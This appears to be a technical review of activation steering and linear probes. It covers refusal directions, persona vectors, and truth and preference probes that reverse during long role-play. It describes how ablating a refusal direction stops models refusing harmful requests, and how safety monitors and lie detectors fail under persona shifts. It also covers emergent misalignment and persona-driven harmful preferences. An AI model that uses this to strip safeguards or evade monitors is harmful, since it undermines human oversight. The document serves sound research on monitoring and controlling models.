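# Robustness of single-direction steering to changes of persona and context

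## What a concept direction is and how a change of persona can defeat it

Activation steering is a family of methods for controlling a large language model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining it or changing its parameters. Most of these methods assume that a concept such as refusal, honesty or flattery corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Someone who has found the direction can push the activations along it, remove their component along it, or monitor that component for signs of unwanted behavior.

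Researchers usually look for the direction while the model is answering a short question in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant. The same model may later play a villain in a story or be many exchanges into an argument about its own consciousness. If the direction stops working in such conversations, a safety measure built on it fails where an operator would most want it.

### Activations, directions and probes

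A language model splits text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, a vector of a few thousand numbers (3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and inspect their activations. Each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The activations therefore form a running sum, called the residual stream, and an edit at one layer carries through to all later layers. Layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so the current token's activation depends on the conversation so far, and the same question has different activations after a recipe than after an hour of role-play.

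The usual recipe for a concept direction is the difference in means. Take two sets of examples, one with the concept and one without, record the activation h at one layer for each example, average within each set, and subtract:

v = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels, and v keeps the differences, including accidental ones. If the harmful requests in a data set happen to be longer than the harmless ones, part of v will represent length. The vector also depends on which contexts and token positions the activations came from, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) treats that choice as a design decision separate from the arithmetic that turns activations into a vector. A direction averaged over an assistant's answers is a direction for assistant contexts, and whether it works in other contexts has to be tested.

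A probe uses a direction only to read an activation. The most common kind, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fit such a probe to the activations of yes/no answers so that it separates factual answers from non-factual ones. The weights form a direction, and the probe draws a flat boundary across it, with "factual" on one side and "non-factual" on the other. An accurate probe is evidence that the information is present in the activation, but it takes an intervention to find out whether the later layers use that information to produce the answer.

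Two interventions cover most of the literature. Addition gives every activation the same push,

h → h + αv

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Projection removal, which many papers call ablation, deletes the part of the activation that lies along v:

h → h − ⟨h,v⟩v

Here ⟨h,v⟩ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and v must have length 1. If v had length 2, the removal formula would subtract four times the component. For example, with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), addition with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and removal gives (0, 4). Removal sets the component along v to zero, so it raises a negative component and leaves an activation with no component along v unchanged. Another option, capping, changes an activation only when its component along v falls outside a set range.

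### A refusal direction and a set of persona vectors

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result of this kind. The researchers computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it from the residual stream stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that refusal depends on the direction and that adding the direction is enough to cause refusal.

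The claim that refusal has a single direction now looks too simple, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. In the original experiments, removing the direction from the same weights could also succeed or fail depending on the text before the request. Some chat models come with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the conversation. Arditi and colleagues found that removal was far less effective on Llama-2 models with the system prompt than without it, while Qwen models showed no such gap.

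"Persona" is a looser term than "activation". Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that the field has no precise definition, and that papers use persona, trait, role and character interchangeably. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use the term for the characters that a network learns to simulate during pre-training, the first phase of training, when it learns to predict text. These include real people, fictional characters and AI systems. To continue a story about a person, a network needs some model of what that person wants. A later phase, post-training, refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account covers.

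For most of the experiments, "persona" can be defined broadly as the character a model speaks as, including its traits, beliefs and aims. The default persona is the helpful assistant that post-training produces. A persona shift is a move away from that default. Prompts, long conversations, steering and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set) can each cause a shift.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues extended the difference in means from single acts, such as refusal, to character traits. Their automated pipeline takes a trait's name and a plain description of it, then writes instructions that elicit the trait and instructions that suppress it. The target model answers questions under both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who reuse the method, describe the remaining steps. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and the researchers keep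 only answers above a threshold on both scores. They average the residual-stream activation at one layer over all the tokens of each answer, then average over the answers for each type of instruction. The persona vector is the mean for the eliciting instructions minus the mean for the suppressing ones.

Chen and colleagues worked mainly with evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). Adding the evil vector made the model write about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user. The vectors could also monitor the model's character during use. When fine-tuning changed a trait, the change correlated strongly with movement of the activations along the matching vector, so the vectors could flag harmful training data in advance. Subtracting the vector after bad fine-tuning reversed the change in the model's character but reduced its general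 ability somewhat. Adding the vector *during* fine-tuning worked better, because it supplied the shift in character that the training data would otherwise have caused.

Despite its name, a persona vector represents one trait, not a whole character. Like other concept directions, it is computed from activations recorded under particular instructions. There is some evidence that such directions persist through training. In OLMo-3-7B, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract persona vectors as early as 0.22% of the way through pre-training, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model, after trillions of tokens of further training. Results on Apertus-8B were qualitatively similar. But the steering tests used neutral prompts, so these directions may still fail when a user asks the finished model to adopt a persona, such as a pirate.

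### Rotation, crossing and readout

A persona shift can defeat a fixed direction in three ways.

A change of persona may rotate the direction. The model still represents the concept along a line, but a difference in means taken under the new persona points somewhere else, so the old vector only partly matches it. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports this cosine for a truth direction. Fine-tuning a model into a persona left the direction almost in place, with a cosine of about 0.97, or 14 degrees. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour such as insecure code makes a model broadly malicious, gave a cosine of about 0.58, or 55 degrees. The paper takes this difference as suggestive evidence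 that emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview, whereas role-play selects a persona.

A concept's direction also varies under milder changes of context. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variance in direction to a concept taking different forms in different contexts, which no single vector can represent. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) finds that a one-sentence instruction to adopt a political perspective changes how a model's concepts relate to one another, so that "liberal" has different associations under different perspectives. If that is right, rotation is too simple a description, because concepts also move relative to one another. The paper does not rule out a classifier that works across contexts, but it warns that simple probes are liable to fail.

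Crossing is a different problem, in which the direction stays the same but the activations of particular statements move to the other side of a probe's boundary. For example, the activation for the answer "no" to the question of whether the model has conscious experience may lie on the factual side under the default persona and on the non-factual side after a long role-play. Lampinen and colleagues report this pattern in Gemma 3 27B. Answers to basic science questions mostly stayed on the same side, so a routine check of the probe on general knowledge would miss the failure.

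The problem may also lie in the readout, the way later layers turn an activation into behaviour. The signal is still present along the same direction and with the same sign, but it no longer has the same effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a case in Qwen2.5. A direction for a misaligned persona is already readable in the base model, which has only been pre-trained, but steering along it mostly makes the text incoherent and does not produce coherent misbehaviour. After fine-tuning, the same weights express broad misalignment more strongly in the plain format of the training data than in chat format. The paper calls this a gap between representation and expression, and does not attribute it to a particular circuit.

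*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests readout in Llama and Qwen models by keeping the task the same but having the prompt assign new output labels to the answers. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of the steering vector did not reverse to match. If the vector had changed an internal estimate of the right answer, its effect should have changed with the labels, so one plausible reading is that it pushed the models towards particular output words. Such a vector could be mistaken for a concept direction if the format were never changed.

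All three failures can look the same, because in each case a vector that used to work has stopped working. Telling them apart takes further measurements in the new context. If the direction is recomputed there and differs from the old one, that suggests rotation, and if steering with the new direction restores the behaviour, rotation was probably the problem. If steering with the new direction also fails, the problem may be in the readout. If the old probe mislabels statements whose truth is known, that indicates crossing.

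### The arithmetic of a fixed direction

The effect of steering in a given context has a simple first approximation. Fix a context c, and let B be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-odds that the answer opens with a refusal. Hold everything else in the context constant. B is then a function of the activation h at the layer under edit, because the layers above it carry out a fixed computation. Let g(c) be the gradient of B in context c, the vector of rates at which B changes as each entry of h changes. For a small step,

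B(h + αv) − B(h) ≈ α⟨v, g(c)⟩

Interpretability researchers call the same estimate attribution patching and use it to predict the effect of swapping one activation for another without running the swap. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) studies its errors in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) defines a measured counterpart to the dot product, called steerability, as the slope of a line fitted to a behaviour score against steering strength. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

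In this formula, α and v are constant, and the context enters only through g(c). g(c) would drop out if the edit came at the end of the network. Under the linear representation hypothesis, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) sets it out, the probability of an output token is proportional to the exponential of the dot product between the final representation and a fixed vector for that token. Adding αv to the final representation therefore changes the log-odds between two tokens by α times the dot product of v with the difference of their fixed vectors, whatever the context. Steering at an earlier layer lets the later layers combine the edit with the rest of the context.

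If v and g(c) have unit length, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. To first order, the effect of steering is then α at 0 degrees, 0.5α at 60 degrees, zero at 90 degrees and −0.5α at 120 degrees. An operator who adds an honesty direction at 120 degrees to the gradient therefore makes the model less honest. This can happen even when the model still represents honesty, because the gradient only has to be more than 90 degrees from v.

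The effect of projection removal depends on the angle between v and the signal it should delete. Suppose the signal has size a along a unit vector u, and the persona shift has turned u away from v by θ. Removal takes out a cos θ along v and leaves a(u − v cos θ), which has length a sin θ. At 30 degrees, half of the signal remains. With the angles from the truth-direction example, about a quarter would remain at 14 degrees and about four fifths at 55. The consequence for behaviour again depends on the readout. The remainder's component along u is only a sin²θ, so if the later layers respond to nothing else, the effective leftover at 30 degrees is a quarter of the original signal.

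The formulas also show which methods each failure affects. Removal subtracts ⟨h,v⟩v from h, so its first-order effect on behaviour is −⟨h,v⟩⟨v, g(c)⟩, where ⟨h,v⟩ is the amount of signal present and ⟨v, g(c)⟩ is how the later layers respond to it. The table assumes that only one thing changes at a time and that when the concept rotates, the gradient rotates with it.

| Change under the new persona | Probe along v | Adding αv | Removing the component along v |
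| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The concept's direction rotates | Weaker signal, reversed past 90 degrees | Weaker push, reversed past 90 degrees | Part of the signal survives |
| A statement crosses to the other side | Wrong label | Same push from a different starting point | Push in the opposite direction |
| The readout changes | Label still correct | Weaker, absent or reversed effect | Weaker, absent or reversed effect |

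The crossing row is the least obvious. If the component along v has gone from positive to negative, deleting it raises what deletion used to lower. Adding v has the same effect whatever the component's sign, so a steering test could succeed while a probe on the same direction mislabels the statement. If the readout has changed instead, the probe still labels statements correctly even though the direction no longer controls anything. Real cases are probably a mix of these. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering could have opposite effects at different points in one conversation, which crossing alone would not produce to first order.

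These first-order examples use angles of 60 and 120 degrees because their cosines are easy, not because anyone measured them. The approximation also gets worse as steering gets stronger. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) derives steering vectors as approximations to fine-tuned weights and bounds the error by a term that grows with the square of the steering strength. The exact vector to add depends on the prompt, so the paper averages over prompts to get a single vector. Its bound on the squared error from averaging grows with the square of the distance between the two most distant activations in the data. The average is therefore less trustworthy for a persona whose activations are far from the others, although the bound only limits how large the error can be.

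Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, estimated the second-order behaviour directly in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They identified the 15 directions, out of 3,584 or 4,096 depending on the model, along which the response curves most sharply. An ordinary difference-in-means vector has only 1 to 5% of its squared length in those 15 directions. Steering along that small component alone reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, on 53 to 100% of inputs. Removing the component left a vector nearly identical to the original, with a cosine above 0.974, but the new vector outperformed the original in open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested.

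Concept vectors can also point in different directions and still steer about equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found this when it compared vectors from seven types of training prompt on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Similarly, the earliest persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted already steered the model, although they had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. This is possible because the effect of steering depends on the angle between the vector and the gradient, which a comparison of old and new concept vectors does not measure. For example, two unit vectors at 45 degrees to the gradient, on opposite sides of it, are perpendicular to each other, but each has an effect of 0.71α. A large rotation is therefore a good reason to test the old vector under the new persona, but not proof that the old vector has failed.

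A reversed effect under a new persona does not prove that the persona caused the reversal. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved the answer the wrong way on about one-third of samples in ordinary tests across 36 data sets. An experiment that reports reversals under a new persona should also report the reversal rate under the default persona.

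## A factuality direction that misreads statements later in a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tracked their factuality probe's scores turn by turn through conversations. Their main model was the 27-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3. In two of the conversations, the probe eventually scored false answers above true ones on the topic under discussion.

### The margin score and the opposite-day control

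The experiment starts with yes/no questions written by a language model. The model also rewrote each question so that the opposite answer became true, because otherwise a probe could score well by learning that "yes" is usually right. The researchers removed ambiguous cases by hand. One set of questions is generic and covers basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). The other sets each cover the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

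The researchers append each question to the conversation and fill in the answer themselves, once with "yes" and once with "no". They record the residual-stream activation at the answer token, so each question has one activation for the true answer and one for the false answer, regardless of which answer Gemma would have chosen. They train a logistic regression to separate the two on 90% of the generic questions and check it on the remaining 10%.

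A single number, the margin, then tracks how well the probe separates a set of questions:

margin = Σ [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)]

φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, and the sum runs over the questions. The margin is positive when true answers score higher overall and negative when false answers do. Since φ is a weighted sum plus a constant, the constant cancels, and each term equals ⟨w, h_true − h_false⟩, where w is the vector of probe weights. The margin therefore does not change when both answers' scores shift equally. If the true answer's score falls from 3 to −1 and the false answer's from −2 to −6, the margin stays at 5, but a monitor with its threshold at zero would now label both answers non-factual. Gemma showed some of this shared shift during the consciousness conversation, where all the answers drifted towards the non-factual side in addition to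 the reversal.

A first version of the probe, fitted on questions with no conversation before them, scored false answers above true ones after a three-exchange conversation about opposite day. In that conversation, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answer to everything. The model then claims, in two example exchanges, that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. An ethics direction built the same way also reversed, and both reversals appeared again in Qwen3 14B. Lampinen and colleagues thought it plausible that the probe had learned which answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one because post-training encourages factual replies.

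To address this, they added an opposite-day version of every generic training question, with the factual answer still labeled as factual. A direction that only tracks the expected answer now misclassifies about half of the training data. The main results all use the more robust direction trained on this expanded data.

### Two conversations that reversed the probe

The first conversation is part of a published exchange about whether an AI model is conscious. The second is a role-play about chakras, the energy centres in some spiritual traditions, in which the model begins by describing their power and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma didn't write the replies in either conversation, but the researchers replayed both as though it had.

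In both cases the margin fell below zero for questions on the topic but stayed roughly the same for generic questions. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, roughly where factuality first becomes readable, and persisted through the later layers, so it is unlikely to be an early-layer artefact. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports such an artefact without any role-play. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts mislabelled almost all the negated versions in layers 4 to 10 but recovered in the middle layers.

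Gemma's own answers changed along with the probe. The table shows the share of questions that it answered correctly in each context.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
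| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Gemma scored 0% on the chakra questions, where guessing would give 50%, so it was consistently wrong rather than confused. Accuracy on the identity questions fell to 63.3% after the conversation in which the model claims to be a god, even though those questions belong to the generic set. A check on general facts alone would miss this drop too.

The chakra result is easier to interpret than the one about whether a language model has experiences. That question is disputed, and a "factual" answer to it mostly means the denial that Gemma gives by default. The researchers included the more dramatic chakra conversation partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers.

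To test whether the reversal depended on replaying someone else's words, the team also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as the new replies allowed. The reversal was similar. Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no truth labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent scores to opposite answers, did not solve the problem either. Of 100 runs, 70 found a direction that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly with no context. After a conversation, these directions often did worse than chance on the topic questions and sometimes on generic ones too.

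### Arguments, stories and self-critique

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's scores swing back and forth depending on which side is speaking. A lasting change in Gemma's knowledge would not reverse with every message, so Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations depend on the role the model is playing.

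A test of self-critique supports the same conclusion. The researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its answers, and the model's scripted reply criticises them. The margin on chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not rise above zero. The margin on generic questions unexpectedly shrank, though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers speculate that playing a self-critic makes the model less confident in its later answers.

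Science fiction stories that the model wrote at the user's request had much less effect. One about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the scores. Another, about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name, changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. Subject matter alone therefore does not explain the reversals. The stories are openly fictional and also contain fewer turns in which the model speaks for itself than the conversations do, and the comparison does not show which difference matters.

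Within the Gemma 3 family, the 12B model showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4B model showed little reliable change. This could be an effect of scale or of the small model's weaker handling of long contexts. The test on Qwen3 14B was inconclusive because the model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no context, which left nothing to reverse. The evidence for reversal during conversation therefore comes from one model family and a handful of scripts, since each script needs its own set of questions. It shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

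### Steering before the answer

All of these scores come from a token where the answer is already in place, so they cannot show whether the direction influences what Gemma says. To test this, the researchers fitted a second direction at the token just before the answer. It predicts whether the true answer is "yes", and its training data again include opposite-day questions. With no prior context, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to every question. After the chakra conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "no". In the consciousness conversation, adding it still made "yes" more likely, even though most of Gemma's answers on that topic had become wrong.

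An operator who tested this vector in one long conversation would therefore learn little about how it behaves in another. The test also does not establish the first direction's causal role, because the two directions come from different positions in the text, where activations have different functions.

Crossing alone would not, to first order, reverse the effect of an added vector, so the readout must have changed as well. Gemma's 0% accuracy on chakras suggests one way this might happen. The network may still represent the true answer at this point but, in its role as a god, output the opposite. Adding a vector that represents "the true answer is yes" would then produce "no". After the consciousness conversation, Gemma still answered 36.4% of the topic questions correctly, so its answers were not fully inverted and the vector might keep its usual effect. This conjecture predicts that steering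 would also reverse on opposite day, but the steering tests covered only the empty context and the two conversations.

### Did the statements move, or the direction?

The generic questions are the best evidence on whether the conversation reversed the whole factuality direction. They share the direction w with the chakra questions, so a reversal would have made their margin negative too, but it stayed positive. The simplest explanation is that particular statements crossed the boundary while the direction stayed the same.

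That explanation leaves two gaps. First, within a single topic, measurements along w cannot distinguish a swap of the true and false activations along w from a 180-degree turn of the topic's own truth direction, because both change the sign of ⟨w, h_true − h_false⟩. Second, logistic regression returns only one of many directions that fit its training data, and another might agree with it on science questions and still rank the chakra answers correctly at the end of the conversation. Someone could look for such a direction by training a probe on topic questions from several long conversations, labelled by truth, and testing it on conversations about other topics. The test needs new topics because a probe with thousands of weights can easily memorise a few dozen questions.

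Role-play describes the behaviour but does not explain its mechanism, since Lampinen and colleagues did not establish which parts of the network move the statements, or how. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) offers one idea about where such behaviour might come from, building on earlier work by Joshi and colleagues. Joshi and colleagues argue that models learn clusters of truthful and untruthful personas from their pre-training text and infer which kind is speaking. If so, a direction for "factual" could partly represent what the current speaker would believe.

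### The answer-basin account

A rival explanation of reversals does without roles altogether. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, start from the probability that a model gives to each answer. An answer's basin is the set of all continuations that express it, and the basin's mass is their total probability:

m(a) = Σ P(y | question), summed over every continuation y that gives answer a

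If three ways of saying "yes" have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the mass of "yes" is their sum, 0.6. According to the hypothesis, the activation at the end of an answer lies further along a shared direction when that answer has more mass. A probe for correctness would then work because correct answers are usually more probable. It would weaken as the masses of the correct and wrong answers get closer, and reverse when the wrong answer becomes more probable.

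In their main test, Yu and colleagues kept the labels fixed and varied the training questions. The correct answer had more mass in one training set, and a wrong answer had more in the other. They compared the resulting probes with a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. On held-out questions, probes from the first set beat the baseline and probes from the second did worse than it, in all 12 combinations of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with three data sets on science, social bias and safety. They also trained a probe only to rank wrong answers by mass, with no correct answers in its training data. In Qwen2.5-7B, it still chose the correct answer to 78% of four-choice science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline.

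Steering behaved similarly in Gemma 3 4B. A single difference-in-means vector between correct and wrong answers favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even if it was wrong.

This account fits much of what happened in Gemma 3 27B. After either conversation, Gemma still preferred the true answer to 95% of general-fact questions, and the margin for those questions stayed positive, as the account predicts. It preferred the false answer to every chakra question, and the margin for those questions reversed, also as predicted. The two-sided argument fits too, if each speaker's position became the more likely answer on that speaker's turn.

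The opposite-day control fits less well with the idea that the direction tracks only answer mass. Gemma got only 11.8% of general facts right on opposite day, so false answers usually had more probability mass there. The researchers still trained the final direction to rank true answers higher, and a direction that tracked only answer mass would have failed on that half of the data. The steering reversal is also hard to reconcile with this idea. The chakra questions are balanced, so a model that gets all of them wrong prefers "yes" on half and "no" on the other half. A vector that merely strengthened the preferred answer would produce no overall bias, but steering shifted Gemma towards "no".

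The answer-basin experiments also involved no personas or long conversations, and the four main models were only pre-trained. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model, the researchers sampled worked solutions to maths problems. The probe trained on conflicting examples still selected a correct solution for 71% of the problems, against 79% for the other probe, so the conflict weakened it without reversing it. Answer mass is probably one of the things that truth probes detect, though apparently not the only one, and anyone who trains such a probe should control for it.

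### Truth probes under assigned personas

Two other studies in 2026 gave models a persona directly and tested whether truth probes follow the persona's beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses historical characters, because historians know roughly what they believed. Each of the 15 personas has two sets of false statements on matched topics, one that the character would have accepted and one that the character would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether but not that the sun orbits the Earth. Comparing the two sets separates what is true from what the character would say. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, with replications on Qwen 3 8B.

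Role-play changed these scores very little. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, fine-tuning Llama on a character's answers raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Instructions in a prompt also changed the model's answers far more than the probe's scores. Emergent misalignment raised the scores of the most affected falsehoods by 0.28. A heavier form of character training raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by about 0.12. It first distils a written description of the character into the model, then trains the model on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

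The models' behaviour under challenge partly agreed with the probe. The researchers inserted a false claim as the model's own statement, then replied that many experts disagree. The lightly fine-tuned Llama defended its character's false beliefs only 14% of the time. In one example from the study, the model playing Darwin withdraws its claim about the aether, saying he is no physicist, and stays in character. The misaligned model defended its claims 56% of the time and the heavily trained characters 62%. The heavily trained characters thus defended their claims about as often as the misaligned model, although their probe shift was less than half as large, so the probe and the challenge do not measure quite the same thing.

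This seems to contradict the Gemma results. Both teams speak of role-play, but Lampinen and colleagues use it to explain why the representations shifted, while the historical study uses it to describe a model whose representations did not shift. Several differences could explain the conflict, including the model, the length of the context and the kind of claim. A single instruction to be Darwin may not have the same effect as many turns of talk about chakras. The historical study also placed each statement in the user's turn, whereas the Gemma probe read answers in the model's own turn. That difference probably matters less, because moving the statements to the assistant's turn did not significantly change the historical results.

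Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, object that the model might never have made those statements itself. They collected 8,916 answers that Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B wrote, either as an ordinary assistant or under a system prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even when the persona would believe it. They measure AUROC, the chance that a random true answer scores above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every false answer scores above every true one.

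Most existing probes scored well at first, between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every true answer came with the assistant's system prompt and every false one with a persona's, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the researchers placed both answers under the same persona prompt, a probe based on asking the model whether it had just lied fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Another, trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

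The researchers then built tests in which truth conflicts with some other property. When the false answer was always more probable, only one of the earlier probes fell below chance on Llama, which is evidence against answer mass as a complete explanation. Obedience was a more serious confounder. In one test, the correct sum breaks a formatting rule and the wrong sum follows it, and all but one of the earlier probes scored the wrong sum higher. The exception had ranked answers backwards in the ordinary persona test.

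Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe that resembles the opposite-day remedy. Some of its training examples instruct the model to give the wrong answer, but the labels still follow the facts. In these examples, the model puts more than 99% of the probability on the false answer, so the probe can't rely on likelihood or obedience to identify the truth. The probe scored 0.98 on Llama both with separate prompts and with the shared persona prompt, and its average never fell below 0.90 on any of the three models. It did worst on fictional characters. Its lowest score on Llama was 0.89, for a Harry Potter wizard under the shared prompt.

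One of those three models is Gemma 3 27B, the model in which the opposite-day direction reversed. So some linear direction in it still tracks the default assistant's beliefs while the model plays a flat-earther. The new probe may simply be better, because it reads the token that ends the answer instead of the "yes" or "no" and its training data include negated statements. But von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions after a system prompt and left long conversations to future work. Running their probe on the chakra conversation would show whether its direction is more durable or the role-play they tested was just easier.

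## Trait and preference directions measured under different personas

A truth probe can be checked against the same answers under every persona, because the facts don't depend on who is speaking. But a villain favours different tasks from an assistant, so a good preference probe *should* give different scores when the persona changes. Researchers have tested whether one direction can track the preferences of several personas, and their results seem at first to conflict.

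### Steering vectors under changed prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, which introduced the steerability slope. They built difference-in-means vectors for 40 multiple-choice data sets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The data sets cover political and religious beliefs, personality traits, and tendencies such as power-seeking.

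Even with no change of prompt, the effect of steering varied widely between questions. On several data sets, the vector moved the answer in the opposite of the intended direction on almost half of the questions. Answer format explained part of the variation. A vector often worked better when the answer showing the trait was "Yes" or had a particular letter, although the training data balanced both.

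The researchers then added a one-line instruction for or against the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." To measure how well a vector v_A from prompt setting A works in setting B, they divided its slope there by the slope of a vector computed in B:

relative steerability = s(v_A in B) / s(v_B in B)

A value of 1 means the old vector works as well as a new one. The vectors were also scaled to the same length, since a longer vector would otherwise seem to steer better.

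Vectors that worked under the original prompt mostly kept working when the prompt changed. The rank correlation between a data set's original slope and its slope under the changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the slopes were smaller on average, and vectors for several concepts generalised badly.

Vectors also transferred less well between prompts that made the unsteered model behave differently. This relationship was weak, with rank correlations between the behaviour gap and relative steerability of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The gap correlated much more strongly with the cosine between the two settings' vectors (−0.63 and −0.86). So when a prompt changes a model's behaviour, a vector recomputed under that prompt tends to point in a different direction, but the original vector doesn't necessarily steer much worse.

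*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an abstract from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests the effect of personas more directly. The researchers recomputed trait vectors while the model played characters set by a prompt, which is a stronger intervention than a single sentence about one trait. They report that the same trait has a materially different representation under different personas, and that the differences are consistent across traits and personas. Larger differences between vectors went with differences in steering and in how well probes worked.

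The abstract names one trait, assertiveness, but no models, and it reports no cosine similarities or performance losses. It therefore supports the claim that the vectors change, but it can't be used to estimate how much performance an operator would lose by keeping the old vector. Its warning that probes and steering vectors "may degrade" away from the default persona is suitably cautious.

### A preference vector that works for seven personas

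Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from a model's choices instead of its character traits. They showed the model two tasks at a time and let it pick one to complete. From many such choices, they fitted a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to pick. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary chat requests, maths problems and harmful requests.

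A linear probe then learned to predict these utilities from the activation at the token that closes the user's message, before the model starts its response. The probe's weights are the preference vector. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. On tasks from topics left out of the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

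Such a probe could succeed by recognising only the kind of task. To check this, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a separate text-embedding model, which turns text into a vector but doesn't make the choices. They then tested both probes on 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless rewrite on the same topic. Each request was followed by a prewritten answer that fulfilled it.

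Under Gemma's default persona, the preference probe scored the harmless versions higher by an average of 4.52. When Gemma was prompted to play Damien Kross, a sadist who enjoys cruelty, the probe scored the harmful versions higher by 1.15. The text-embedding probe still scored the harmless versions higher, so the words of the conversation alone probably don't explain the reversal. In Qwen, the gap shrank under the sadist prompt but did not reverse.

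The probe also responded to much smaller changes. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for the relevant tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In another test, the researchers edited one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the character a new interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task matching that interest had the largest score increase of the 50 tasks.

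For the test across personas, Gilg and colleagues used the default assistant and six prompted characters:

- an AI that claims to have an inner life
- a mathematician
- a power-hungry strategist
- a contrarian
- a slacker
- the sadist.

These personas were chosen from a larger set because their preferences differed from one another. If they had all liked the same tasks, a probe could have appeared to transfer without picking up anything about the new persona.

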